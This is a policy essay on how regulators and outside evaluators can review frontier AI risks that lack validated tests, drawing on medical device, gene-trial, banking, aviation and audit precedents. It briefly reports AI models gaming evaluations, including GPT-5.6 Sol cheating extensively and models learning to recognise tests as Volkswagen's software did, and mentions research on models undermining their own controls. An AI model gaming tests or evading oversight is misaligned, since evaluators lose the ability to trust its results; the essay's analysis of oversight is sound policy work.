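In 1997 Congress created De Novo classification as a way out of automatic class III designation, according to the FDA's *Evaluation of Automatic Class III Designation (De Novo) Summaries*. The manufacturer describes the device's benefits and risks and submits performance data, and the FDA decides whether the controls of class I or II would be enough. Under the FDA's *Medical Device De Novo Classification Process* (2021), a device belongs in class III if there is too little information to support a lower class and the device either supports life, is of substantial importance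 to health, or might pose an unreasonable risk. The rule thus depends on both how little is known about the device and how serious the consequences could be, and the manufacturer must supply the missing evidence.

When the FDA moves a device into class I or II, the decision applies to the whole type, so later manufacturers can use 510(k) instead of repeating the full process. For example, in 2018 the FDA granted a De Novo request for IDx-DR, software that detects a diabetic eye disease without a doctor interpreting the image. The manufacturer had tested it on 900 patients at 10 primary care sites. The FDA set special controls for software of this kind, and these applied to a competing product, EyeArt, which it cleared through 510(k) in 2020.

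The De Novo route did not work well at first. A manufacturer had to submit a 510(k) application that it expected to fail and wait for the FDA to reject it before it could make a De Novo request. The FDA had no time limit for deciding. FDA Law Blog's *Long Time Passing* (2024), written by lawyers who work on FDA regulation, calls the route "basically a failure" for its first fifteen years. In 2012, Congress let manufacturers apply directly and set a 120-day target for reviews. After that, the average number of requests granted each year rose sharply.

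The FDA still grants a few dozen De Novo requests a year, compared with roughly 3,000 clearances through 510(k). In a later agreement with the industry, it aimed to decide 70% of De Novo requests within 150 days by 2022. The 150 days exclude time spent waiting for a manufacturer to answer questions, so the total wait can be much longer.

De Novo is a good model for turning a reviewer's judgement into a test that others can use. However, it usually moves a device only from strict to lighter review, because the FDA also examines 510(k) applications. An AI developer that left independent review under the proposed trigger would go back to deciding alone. Regulators would need stronger evidence to allow that than the FDA needs to let a manufacturer use 510(k).

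### Gene-transfer trials

In a gene-transfer trial, researchers introduce genetic material into a person, usually to treat a disease. When such trials began, few people knew how to judge their risks. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main U.S. funder of medical research, used its Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee, a group of scientists, doctors, ethicists and members of the public, to examine the trials.

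Researchers had to submit for review every gene-transfer trial at an institution that received NIH money for research on recombinant DNA, which scientists make by joining genetic material from different sources. Because the technology and the funding triggered review, nobody had to decide first whether a valid safety test existed. Committee members chose the most novel or worrying proposals from the submissions for public discussion.

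From 1997, the committee could advise on a trial but not approve or reject it. The FDA could stop a trial, and local boards also reviewed each one. The death of 18-year-old Jesse Gelsinger in 1999 showed a weakness of this arrangement. The committee had discussed the plan for his trial, and the researchers had agreed to inject the modified virus into the bloodstream instead of delivering it directly to the liver. The FDA later had them return to direct delivery, and nobody told the committee. It is not clear that injection into the bloodstream would have saved him, but the committee's review no longer covered the actual trial.

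#### The proposal to keep review for exceptional trials

The Scientist reported that by 2013 the NIH had required this additional review for nearly four decades, and that researchers regarded it as a burden. The Institute of Medicine, an independent advisory body, then examined whether the review was still useful. According to Medical Xpress' *New IOM report assesses oversight of clinical gene transfer protocols* (2013), the Institute found that most trials were no longer novel or controversial enough to need the committee, and that reviewing them individually added little to the other checks.

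The Institute of Medicine's *Oversight and Review of Clinical Gene Transfer Protocols* (2014) recommended keeping the committee for exceptional cases. The other regulators and boards would have to be unable to review the trial adequately, and the trial would have to meet at least one of three criteria:

- It used a new carrier, genetic material or delivery method for the first time in humans, so the risk was unknown.
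- Its safety data came from a new preclinical model, such as a new type of animal test, whose value nobody had confirmed.
- It might have toxic effects that were not widely known, which would make it hard for the usual bodies to assess.

The second criterion nearly defines immature measurement. Researchers might have reassuring results from a new animal model but no evidence that the model predicts harm in people. The Institute of Medicine considered this a reason for outside experts to examine the whole argument for the trial.

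The NIH adopted a version of the proposal in 2016. The committee would generally review a trial only if a local board reviewing it decided that the trial would benefit significantly from the committee's advice. A board that failed to recognise a weak preclinical model would therefore have no reason to ask for that advice, even though its trial might need it most.

In 2019, the NIH ended the committee's review of individual trials altogether, arguing that the field had matured and that the FDA and local boards already provided adequate oversight. It renamed the committee and gave it the broader task of advising on emerging biotechnologies, roughly as the Institute of Medicine had suggested.

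The committee's history supports having an exit rule, because a review that is useful for the first trials can become a routine delay for later ones. But the change also meant that other researchers could no longer learn from the debate over an unusual trial before it began. The committee discussed trials in public, whereas the FDA keeps much of what sponsors submit confidential.

### Bank trading risks with too little data

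Banks that trade bonds, currencies and other assets must hold capital, which is their own money that can absorb losses. The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision writes international standards for how much they need. Its *Minimum capital requirements for market risk* (2019) allows a bank to calculate the amount with its own model if its supervisor approves. The model simulates changes in risk factors, such as exchange rates and interest rates, to estimate expected shortfall, the average loss in the worst 2.5% of cases.

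A risk factor needs enough real prices before the bank can include it in this model. The bank can meet the requirement in either of two ways, counting no more than one price per day:

- It finds at least 100 real prices over the previous 12 months.
- It finds at least 24 real prices over that period, with at least four in every 90 days.

A factor that fails both tests is called non-modellable. The bank must exclude it from the main calculation and hold capital against the loss the factor would cause in a severe scenario. That scenario must be at least as cautious as the main model. If the bank cannot produce a scenario that its supervisor accepts, it must assume the maximum possible loss.

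The rules also limit how far a bank can assume that its losses will not all happen together. Apart from certain factors specific to individual companies, the bank combines the scenario losses, L, as follows:

capital charge = √[(0.6 × sum of L)² + 0.64 × sum of L²]

Suppose a bank has two non-modellable factors, each with a scenario loss of €10 million. The charge is √(144 + 128), or about €16.5 million. In the main model, the charge could be much lower if one position usually gains when the other loses. Without enough data to establish this relationship, the bank gets only limited credit for diversification.

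The bank counts prices and applies a formula, so no independent reviewer has to judge each factor. Its supervisor must still approve the overall model and can challenge the data. A similarly mechanical rule lets a factor return to the main model when it has enough usable prices, and removes it again if trading later falls too low.

The test is easy to apply because it measures the amount of data, which is only a proxy for how well the bank understands the risk. A factor could pass because of regular trading in calm markets, which is weak evidence of how it would behave in a crisis. An AI rule that counted tests would have the same flaw, since a developer could run thousands of poorly designed evaluations without learning how dangerous its model was.

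The charge has also changed under pressure. The Basel Committee's 2016 version allowed no more than a month between prices, which was a problem for assets traded mainly at certain times of year. It also gave no credit for diversification across most non-modellable factors. The committee relaxed both rules in 2019. The EU postponed its new market-risk requirements in 2024 and again in 2025, the second time until January 2027, because it feared that its banks would be disadvantaged if other countries moved more slowly. There is therefore little evidence yet of how European banks will respond to the charge.

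### Which triggers are automatic

The device and radio rules show that an automatic trigger can work when the condition is easy to check. The FDA can determine whether an equivalent device is on the market, anyone can look up a standard in the Official Journal, and the Basel rule uses a number. None of these rules lets the company decide whether it understands the risk well enough.

| Case | What triggers the stricter treatment | Is it automatic? | Who reviews | How it ends |
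|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU radio equipment | No harmonised standard, incomplete use of one, or a relevant restriction | Yes, for certain requirements | A notified body | The manufacturer fully applies an adequate standard |
| New U.S. medical devices | No equivalent device on the market | Yes | The FDA | The FDA defines suitable controls and lowers the class |
| U.S. gene-transfer trials, before 2016 | The technology and NIH funding | Submission was automatic, but public discussion was not | The NIH committee, as an adviser | The NIH narrowed the review in 2016 and ended it in 2019 |
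| U.S. gene-transfer trials, 2016 to 2019 | Exceptional novelty or uncertainty | Usually not, because a local board had to ask | The NIH committee, as an adviser | The NIH ended the review |
| Bank trading risks | Too few real prices for a risk factor | Yes | No reviewer for each factor | The factor gains enough usable prices |

The more closely a condition describes the real problem, the harder it is to apply automatically. "Relies on a preclinical model of unconfirmed value" describes immature measurement well, but recognising it takes expertise. Anyone can check whether a risk "has fewer than 24 prices", though a bank may understand the risk better or worse than that count suggests. The radio rules partly avoid this trade-off because the Commission made one expert judgement about the standard's update criteria, and anyone could then apply the result to individual products.

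An AI regulator could do the same by keeping a public list of risks and the methods it accepts for measuring them. Every developer would need a review for any risk without an accepted method. The regulator would still have to judge the methods, but not separately for each model. Developers would also have less opportunity to argue that their case was an exception.

### Which rules reward better measurement

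The Basel charge gives a company the clearest reason to improve its measurement. A bank that finds enough real prices, including from outside data suppliers, can reduce its own capital requirement without waiting for an official to write a new standard.

De Novo rewards the first manufacturer less directly. That company pays for the studies and waits for the FDA's decision, and competitors can then use the easier route. The first company still gets a lower risk class for its own device and an early start in the market. AI developers would face a similar problem if one of them paid to validate a test for biological risk and all its rivals could then stop submitting to independent review. Shared funding might be necessary, especially for tests that would take years to develop.

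Under the radio rules, a company has little reason to develop a better test alone, because it can return to certifying its own products only when a standard is officially listed. Individual researchers had no way to exempt themselves from the gene-transfer committee's review. Knowledge improved because researchers ran more trials, and the review continued until the NIH decided it was no longer worthwhile.

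A penalty for uncertainty could work for AI. Regulators might require stronger safeguards or restrict who could use a model until its developer produced better evidence about an unmeasured risk. Anthropic and OpenAI took similar precautions with Claude Opus 4 and GPT-6 Astra, but they chose the measures themselves, whereas a bank has to apply a formula that others wrote.

Capital also covers the loss if the bank's estimate is wrong, which AI safeguards may not be able to do. Money that an AI developer set aside could compensate fraud victims, but it could not undo a pandemic. For the most severe risks, an extra charge would help mainly by changing what the developer does before the harm occurs.

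### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

AI changes faster than the products in these cases. The radio standards took two years to write, and the FDA's target for a De Novo review is several months. By the time a regulator accepts a test for AI, the newest models may already be too capable for it, as the Astra models were for the Zero Energy cyber range. An exit rule for AI would therefore need a way back into review. The Basel test is useful here because it requires banks to keep checking whether their data are still sufficient.

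A frontier model also has no single intended use. The FDA could judge IDx-DR by how accurately it detected one eye disease in a defined group of patients. A general-purpose model might help a user write software, plan a laboratory experiment or carry out a cyberattack, and people will find uses that its developer never considered. A validated test for one use would not justify letting the developer self-certify the whole model. The radio rules suggest a partial solution, since a notified body reviews only particular requirements. A developer could self-certify a model for one risk while independent reviewers continued to assess the others.

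Reviewers may also be harder to find in AI. The gene-transfer committee could recruit university scientists who understood the experiments but did not work on the trial under review. In AI, much of the relevant experience is inside a few companies, because few other organisations can train a frontier model. The FDA can also refuse to authorise a device until the manufacturer supplies the data the agency needs, but most government AI institutes depend on developers' cooperation. A committee with the same advisory role as the NIH's would be weaker in AI unless the law guaranteed it access.

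Other industries can often learn about risks from small-scale use. A gene-transfer trial may begin with a handful of patients whom doctors watch closely, and researchers can stop if someone becomes ill. AI developers can do the same by giving a model to a few users first. This works for harms that appear quickly and stay limited, such as unreliable medical advice. It works less well for a model that behaves differently once it has more freedom. It also works less well when anyone can download a model's parameters, because the developer cannot recall the copies.

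## Are outside reviewers more honest than developers?

Outside reviewers are not reliably more honest than the companies they assess. In the Indian state of Gujarat, environmental auditors whom factories chose and paid routinely reported illegal pollution as legal. Most of the false reporting stopped when researchers changed who chose, paid and checked the auditors. Some leading AI evaluators take no money from the companies they assess, which removes one source of bias. But the companies still decide which evaluators get access and what to show them, and can remove evidence from the published findings.

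### Why self-interest has more room when measurement is weak

A developer that has spent heavily on a model wants to release it, and this can influence its safety decision. When there is an accepted test, with the passing score and scoring method fixed in advance, the developer can get a better result only by making the model safer or falsifying the data. Without one, the developer chooses the test, decides which score would be worrying and interprets the result, and it can favour release in each of these decisions without lying.

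Suppose a model is dangerous and the developer could reasonably use any of five tests, each with a 20% chance of missing the danger. If a rule specified one test in advance, the developer would get a reassuring result 20% of the time. If the developer could run all five, and the tests' errors were independent, it would get at least one reassuring result about 67% of the time (1 − 0.8⁵). Its staff might sincerely believe that the reassuring test was the best one. Outsiders who saw all five results would have no agreed way to show that the staff were wrong.

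A developer and a reviewer can disagree about how to describe a number that neither disputes. In a public report in August 2026, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, but by less than a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version expressed less certainty. Its central estimate was just below two, and Anthropic thought this more likely to be too high than too low, but still considered a figure above two plausible. METR read the private version and calculated that one of the company's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97. It suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

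Anthropic's public statement was consistent with its central estimate but sounded more certain than the private report, on a question where a doubling matters under the company's own policy. Readers learned of the difference only because an outsider had seen both versions.

### Whether liability, reputation and staff restrain developers

A developer also has selfish reasons to be careful. If its model causes a disaster, the developer could face lawsuits and lose customers and the employees it most needs. These pressures may help explain why OpenAI tightened its controls on GPT-6 Astra more than three weeks before it confirmed that the model had reached the Critical threshold for hacking.

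Liability weakens as the possible harm grows, because a company cannot pay more than it owns. A company worth $500 billion that caused $5 trillion of damage would bear at most a tenth of the cost. Courts also often have to decide whether a company took reasonable care. If experts have not agreed on how to test for a risk, the company can defend a wide range of methods as reasonable.

A developer's reputation depends on what customers can see. Customers notice at once if a rival releases a better model, but they may never hear about a dangerous ability that nobody has misused.

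Employees know much more than customers or courts, and some have resigned or spoken publicly over safety. However, many own a stake in the company and can be penalised for speaking out. Until 2024, departing OpenAI employees had to promise not to criticise the company or risk losing equity they had already earned. OpenAI dropped these terms from its exit agreements after the news site Vox reported them.

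### What Boeing's own staff approved on the 737 MAX

Boeing had all these reasons to avoid an accident, yet two of its 737 MAX aircraft crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. Regulators around the world then grounded the model. The US grounding lasted 20 months. Boeing later agreed to pay more than $2.5 billion to settle a criminal charge that it had conspired to defraud the US regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA).

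In both crashes, a faulty sensor activated MCAS, software that could push the aircraft's nose down without a command from the pilots. The FAA had to certify the aircraft, but it authorised Boeing employees to do much of this work on its behalf, including approving the safety assessments that covered MCAS.

Boeing's safety assessments assumed that pilots would recognise an unwanted activation of MCAS and respond quickly. The US National Transportation Safety Board (2019), in *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process and the Effects of Multiple Alerts and Indications on Pilot Performance*, found that Boeing had tested pilots' reactions to the nose-down movement alone. Boeing had not simulated the sensor failure that would set off MCAS along with several alarms, so the test it chose left out much of what made the real emergency confusing.

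After an 18-month investigation, a US House of Representatives committee reported in *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) that a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond when the MCAS flight-control software activated in a simulator, and had considered the result catastrophic. The committee found no evidence that Boeing had told the FAA. In a 2016 internal survey of Boeing employees authorised to do certification work for the FAA, 39% of those who answered said they felt undue pressure, and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it. Some Boeing staff were concerned, but their concern did not prevent the accidents.

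The *Joint Authorities Technical Review* (2019), by experts from the FAA, NASA and nine other aviation authorities, found that the FAA knew too little about MCAS and was too little involved to assess Boeing's work independently, but it did not conclude that delegation was unsafe in itself. Key FAA engineers did not know that Boeing had made the software much more powerful during development. According to the US Department of Transportation's inspector general, they first reviewed it in detail only after the first crash.

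The case shows how a regulator can miss the feature that most needs an outside check if it relies on the manufacturer to point it out. In 2020, Congress barred the FAA from delegating certain work on critical design features until the agency has checked the manufacturer's assumptions about how pilots will behave. But the case does not show that self-certification usually fails, since aircraft makers have certified many safe aircraft with delegated staff.

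### How auditors in Gujarat became more truthful

Hiring an outsider does not solve the problem if the outsider depends on the company. Gujarat requires many of its most polluting factories to submit an annual audit by a private firm, which the factory traditionally chose and paid. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013) reports a two-year experiment, conducted with the state's pollution regulator, that randomly assigned about half of 473 factories to a new audit system and left the others in the old one.

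The new system had three main parts:

- Random assignment: the researchers allocated auditors to factories by lottery, so an auditor could not win business by being lenient.
- Central payment: auditors received a fixed fee from a common pool, and a factory could not withhold it.
- Back-checks: technical staff revisited a random sample of factories and measured the same pollutants again. In the second year, auditors whose reports had been more accurate earned more.

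Under the old system, auditors reported that only 7% of factories exceeded the limit for particles in smoke, but the researchers' measurements showed that 59% did. Many of the auditors' readings were just below the limit, which suggests that they chose numbers that would pass. Auditors in the new system were about 80% less likely to report an illegal reading as legal.

Some firms audited factories in both groups during the same period and reported more truthfully under the new system. Because the firms were the same, the difference came from the incentives.

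The factories also cut their emissions by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, or about a fifth of the typical variation between factories. The dirtiest factories made the largest cuts. They had the most to fear from an accurate report because the regulator reserved its most severe penalties for extreme violations. More honest reports might not have changed the factories' behaviour if nobody had acted on them.

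This trial is the strongest evidence here that changing reviewers' incentives can make them more honest, because random selection rules out cleaner factories having chosen better auditors. The researchers introduced random assignment, central payment and back-checks together, so the trial cannot show how much each contributed. Back-checks also require something that a second team can measure. If a risk has no valid test, a second AI evaluator can check the first one's calculations and sources, but both could still be wrong even if they agree.

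### How a breast implant maker deceived its certifier

A reviewer can also fail by not looking closely enough. The French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) filled many of its breast implants with cheap industrial silicone that regulators had not approved. Around 300,000 women worldwide received the company's implants. EU law required an outside certifier, called a notified body, to approve PIP's quality system, and PIP hired and paid the German company TÜV Rheinland to do this.

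According to the EU's Court of Justice in *Schmitt v TÜV Rheinland* (2017), TÜV visited PIP eight times between 1998 and 2008 and announced every visit in advance. It never examined PIP's business records or had the implants inspected. Records of silicone purchases could have revealed the fraud. PIP's founder told police that employees hid the evidence before the visits. The French medicines regulator uncovered the fraud during an inspection in March 2010, after an unusual number of implants ruptured.

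The court ruled that a notified body had no general duty to make unannounced visits, inspect products or examine business records, although it had to act on evidence that a product might not comply. TÜV had checked much of what the rules required, but these checks could not expose a manufacturer determined to deceive it. Being paid by PIP may have discouraged TÜV from inspecting more closely, but the case does not prove this. The EU has since required notified bodies to make unannounced visits to makers of higher-risk devices at least once every five years.

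### Who chooses and pays AI evaluators

These cases suggest four tests of a reviewer's independence: who selects the reviewer, who pays, what the reviewer can see and who can block publication. Three recent arrangements show how far AI evaluators pass them. METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026. In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a team from METR had begun receiving employee-like access. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* introduced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire.

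AI evaluators are most independent in how they are funded. METR accepts no compensation for its risk assessments. It relies mainly on donations, and refuses money from AI companies and donations from employees of frontier developers. But it does use "significant free tokens" from these companies for evaluations, research and engineering, so losing a developer's goodwill would still hurt it. Transluce, a non-profit research lab, also refuses payment for its pilot with OpenAI, although OpenAI covers the computing costs.

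Selection is a weaker point, because the developers chose their evaluators and could have chosen others or none. Under the terms in Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, OpenAI also approves the evaluator's individual staff members and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. These are reasonable grounds for checking people who will work inside the company, but an evaluator that hopes to return has a reason not to send the staff most critical of the developer.

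METR's list of its own work shows the effect of needing permission. METR produced 12 of its 15 model evaluation reports in partnership with developers. The other three covered models from the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Qwen, whose parameters anyone can download. METR can also test other models after release without the developer's help, but it can examine an unreleased model or internal records only if the company agrees.

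The critic Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, because Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has over it and the two organisations are too close. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with staff from some AI labs. Gyges argues that accountants with comparable ties would probably have to withdraw from an audit.

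Close ties can bias a reviewer even if no money changes hands, so refusing payment does not fully answer this objection. But METR's published work is some evidence that it is candid. It criticised the staff survey behind Anthropic's conclusion about Claude Opus 4.6. When Anthropic was going to revise its report, METR published both its original review and an updated one and explained the differences, so readers could see whether its judgement had softened. This does not show what METR would have written if it did not need Anthropic's permission to continue, so Anthropic's power to revoke access is the more serious concern.

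### What AI evaluators can see

OpenAI gave METR access to the final version of GPT-5.6 Sol and a "railfree" version, which presumably lacked the usual safeguards. METR could also read the model's unedited reasoning, and OpenAI answered questions about its internal practices. This was enough for METR to discover that the model cheated extensively, but OpenAI decided which internal incidents to share.

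Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that outsiders have to see more than the finished model. Some dangers may arise while a company uses a model internally, long before release. Others depend on the company's monitoring and procedures, which no test of the model can reveal. Apollo gives the example of the Hugging Face break-in, which arose too early in development for a test of the final model to catch. Like TÜV, an evaluator can work carefully and still miss a problem by examining the wrong thing.

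Anthropic's October arrangement comes closer to what Apollo wants. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), six METR employees have company equipment, office space and a level of access to internal tools similar to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Anthropic also encourages its employees to speak to the METR employees as they would to colleagues who work on alignment risks.

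OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised "employee level" access, according to NPR, but Transluce says its pilot is "not comparable" to that. For six weeks from early December, Transluce's staff can examine a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally. They can also review selected alignment evaluations, many transcripts from training and testing, and documents setting out the case for a model's safety. OpenAI decides whether to grant requests for more. Transluce will publish what it asked for, what OpenAI refused and how the refusals affected its conclusions.

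The other agreements differ in scope. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will spend four months investigating whether models try to undermine their own alignment or the controls on them. METR will examine OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date. It can set its own priorities within that run and search for failures that OpenAI's tests may have missed.

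Goodfire will analyse what happens inside models during training, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) compares this to contract work. It also cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, and that Goodfire declined. Goodfire's work is closer to technical assistance than to independent review, though it may make OpenAI's models safer.

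### Who can block what AI evaluators publish

An honest reviewer cannot inform the public if the company controls what the reviewer publishes. METR worked on GPT-5.6 Sol under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve its post. METR had an informal understanding that the teams would look only for confidential information, and it did not change its conclusions or tone in response to their review.

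However, METR acknowledged that OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions about risk that depended on non-public information, and warned readers not to treat the evaluation as "robust formal oversight". METR said OpenAI did not abuse this power, but readers had to rely on an unwritten understanding for future evaluations. *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role* quotes METR describing its earlier work with Anthropic and OpenAI as "informal" and saying that outside evaluators need formal arrangements.

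Anthropic's October terms are stronger. The company cannot veto publication, but it can require METR to remove information in predefined categories, and it decides what belongs in them. The categories include customer data, legally privileged material and information about model architectures, according to *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026). METR can say publicly whether it considers a redaction justified, but it cannot reveal what was removed.

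METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) shows how much redaction can matter even without a veto. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time employees at the company for over eleven weeks and held around fifteen interviews. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before, though it would not have been surprised by a figure closer to 1.3 or 3 times.

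METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". This concern is legitimate because publishing better research methods could increase the danger that METR was investigating. METR also said that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. When a risk has no accepted measurement, the quality of a review depends largely on how the reviewer weighs such evidence, and the public could not check how METR had weighed it.

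The redaction right in this assessment also covered any non-public information. That is broader than the right in Anthropic's October announcement, so the assessment is not a good test of how narrower categories would work. The comparison with METR's earlier pilot study of four companies is less encouraging, because METR stated there that, apart from the redactions it noted, the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions.

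OpenAI's agreements also let evaluators describe the limits on their work. Apollo can explain how redactions affect its conclusions, and OpenAI may not request a redaction simply because a finding is unfavourable. However, Apollo cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. This rule prevents an evaluator from publishing a misunderstanding as fact, but OpenAI could also use it to keep an employee's accurate warning out of the report by declining to confirm it. Apollo could disclose that OpenAI had declined, but not what the warning was.

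Transluce faces a stricter limit, because it cannot publish any results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. If Apollo is right that some of the most severe risks arise before release, the public will not see some of the most important findings. As a partial safeguard, the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive Transluce's unredacted report. The committee also hears disputes that Transluce cannot resolve with OpenAI's executives. It is separate from the company's management but still part of OpenAI's governance.

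| Test of independence | METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol | METR at Anthropic, October terms | Transluce at OpenAI, November terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who selects the reviewer? | OpenAI agreed to the evaluation | Anthropic | OpenAI, which also approves individual staff |
| Who pays? | METR takes no payment but uses free tokens | METR takes no payment but uses free tokens | Transluce takes no payment; OpenAI covers computing costs |
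| What can the reviewer see? | The model, its reasoning and answers to questions | Internal tools, similar to Anthropic's own risk teams | Selected models, evaluations and records |
| Who can block publication? | OpenAI, for conclusions based on non-public information | Anthropic cannot veto findings but can redact certain categories | OpenAI can request redactions; results on internal-only models stay private |

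None of these arrangements includes the random assignment or systematic back-checks by a separate team that were used in Gujarat. METR's donor funding and Transluce's refusal of payment serve some of the purpose of a central fund, but donors can stop giving, and neither organisation has a legal right to enter a company. Mowshowitz welcomes OpenAI's agreements because they were voluntary, but OpenAI is therefore free not to renew them. According to EconoTimes, Anthropic aims to propose by 15 December 2026 how governments could help fund embedded evaluators, secure their access and protect their independence.

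## Can an outside reviewer judge a risk that nobody can measure?

An outside reviewer can find gaps in a developer's argument and examine evidence that the public never sees, and METR did both in 2026. But a reviewer cannot certify that a model does not pose a risk for which there is no valid test. The main danger is that readers treat a favourable review as a measurement and become overconfident.

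Suppose a developer's test misses 40% of the models that have a dangerous ability, and nobody knows this. An independent team that runs the same test, however honestly, will miss the same models. A regulator who sees two clean results might assume that a dangerous model would pass both only 16% of the time (0.4 × 0.4), but the true figure is still 40%.

In *Escaping AI's Measurement Trap*, Gasser, Mayer-Schönberger and Marco give the Hubble Space Telescope as an example. NASA launched it in 1990 with a main mirror whose shape was wrong by just over two microns, about a fiftieth of the width of a human hair. Tests before launch had wrongly confirmed the shape because the testing instruments were badly calibrated, and nobody had made an effective independent check.

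The essay argues that a deeper problem with AI evaluation is that the tests come from the same industry as the models and are subject to the same commercial pressures. Once developers know how evaluators will judge a model, they optimise for the test. Volkswagen's engineers wrote software that recognised an emissions test and changed how the car ran, and an AI model could learn to do something similar without being told to. An outside reviewer who used the industry's tests would get results distorted in the same ways.

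This argument is weaker for hacking tests, where a successful break-in counts even if the developer trained the model for it.

### Why auditors are supposed to decline such work

Accountants' rule for this situation is that a practitioner must establish, before accepting the work, that the criteria (the benchmarks for judging the subject) are suitable. The rule comes from ISAE 3000, the IAASB's *Assurance Engagements Other Than Audits or Reviews of Historical Financial Information*, an international standard that covers work such as checks on a company's greenhouse gas emissions. The practitioner judges the subject against the criteria and reports a conclusion intended to make readers more confident.

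ICAEW, a professional body for chartered accountants, explains in its guidance that suitable criteria have five characteristics. Each is hard to achieve when an AI risk has no validated test.

| Characteristic | What it requires | A difficulty with AI risks |
|---|---|---|
| Relevance | The criteria help readers make their decisions | A high score on science questions may be a poor guide to whether a novice could build a weapon |
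| Completeness | The criteria omit nothing that could affect the conclusion | A test for full automation of research can miss a dangerous speed-up from partial automation |
| Reliability | Similarly qualified practitioners get reasonably consistent results | Estimates of GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon ran from about 11 to over 270 hours, depending on how METR treated cheating |
| Neutrality | The criteria are free from bias | The developer often chooses the test and the passing score |
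| Understandability | Readers will not interpret the conclusion in very different ways | Developers and reviewers call a risk "very low" without agreeing on a number |

ICAEW adds that "judgments of an individual's experiences" are not suitable criteria. Anthropic's survey of 16 employees about Claude Opus 4.6 would probably be unsuitable for that reason.

If the criteria are unsuitable and nobody can fix them, the practitioner must not accept the work as an assurance engagement unless the law requires it. If the law does require it, the report may not claim to follow ISAE 3000. A practitioner who discovers the problem after accepting the work must consider withdrawing. One who continues must give a qualified or adverse conclusion, or decline to give one. According to ICAEW, criteria that are unsuitable for a stronger level of assurance are also unsuitable for a weaker one, so offering less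 assurance does not solve the problem.

A law requiring formal assurance for risks that have no validated test would therefore compel auditors to do work they must refuse under their own standard. This is a serious objection to requiring a certificate, but a weaker one to requiring a critique, since a reviewer can list the flaws in an argument without vouching for its conclusion. An auditor could also give assurance on a narrower subject, such as whether a developer followed its published procedures.

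ISAE 3000 also allows criteria written for a single engagement. That makes assurance possible in new fields, but who writes the criteria matters a great deal.

### What happened when the EU required audits without agreed methods

The EU's Digital Services Act requires the largest online platforms and search engines to hire an independent auditor every year. The auditor must assess, among other things, how a platform manages the risks of its recommendation algorithms, but the law doesn't specify how much evidence is enough. In the first round, published in late 2024, 17 audit reports followed the assurance standard ISAE 3000, according to KPMG, one of the accounting firms involved.

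Solarova, Mesarčík and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Checkbox*, compared the reports on YouTube, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok. They looked at three duties that are hard to check: giving users control over recommendations, not targeting advertisements at minors through profiling, and not using sensitive data to target advertisements.

YouTube's auditors, from EY, wrote that they had validated "with reasonable accuracy" that the platform distinguished minors from adults, but they gave no accuracy figure or method. The ban on profiling minors applies when a platform is reasonably certain that a user is under 18. For Meta's platforms, EY judged this certainty by the age users had stated. TikTok's auditors, from KPMG, said they lacked the evidence to determine whether users' choices had properly changed their recommendations throughout the audit period.

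TikTok received negative conclusions where its auditors admitted such limits, while the other platforms received positive conclusions despite comparable difficulties. The comparison covers only four reports by two firms, so the pattern may partly reflect differences between EY and KPMG, and the researchers could read only the public versions. Still, the pattern is what we would expect if the false-assurance objection is right, because a reader who compared only the conclusions would have mistaken the auditors' candour for a failure by TikTok.

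The choice of criteria helps explain this. Deloitte, which also audits platforms, says the EU's final rules base the criteria on the benchmarks that a platform's own management uses. Auditors may comment on these benchmarks but not replace them. Holznagel (2025), in *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits*, disputes this reading because the law requires auditors to assess compliance with the law itself. He found no case where EY explained why any of Facebook's definitions was inadequate.

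EY also declined to give any assurance on the design, operation or monitoring of YouTube's algorithms. It reached no conclusion on 14 provisions for Facebook, including the duties to assess and reduce systemic risks, because the European Commission was investigating the platform. An auditor that reaches no conclusion avoids giving false assurance, but it can leave the public with no review of the most important questions.

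FTI Consulting, which audited X, handled this better. The Commission was investigating X's risk assessments too, but FTI examined them anyway and reported that it had "not seen evidence" that they were robust and effective. It also applied named readability tests to X's terms of service, so readers could see the standard behind its judgement. Holznagel acknowledges that X may simply have complied less than other platforms, but FTI showed that an auditor can report missing evidence without being able to measure the risk. KPMG found that the audit report on X was one of two that did not use ISAE 3000.

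Even the weaker audits revealed some details, such as that Facebook takes a duty to handle complaints in a "timely" way to mean within 72 hours. Regulators and critics can now argue about whether that is fast enough.

### What a reviewer can offer without a valid test

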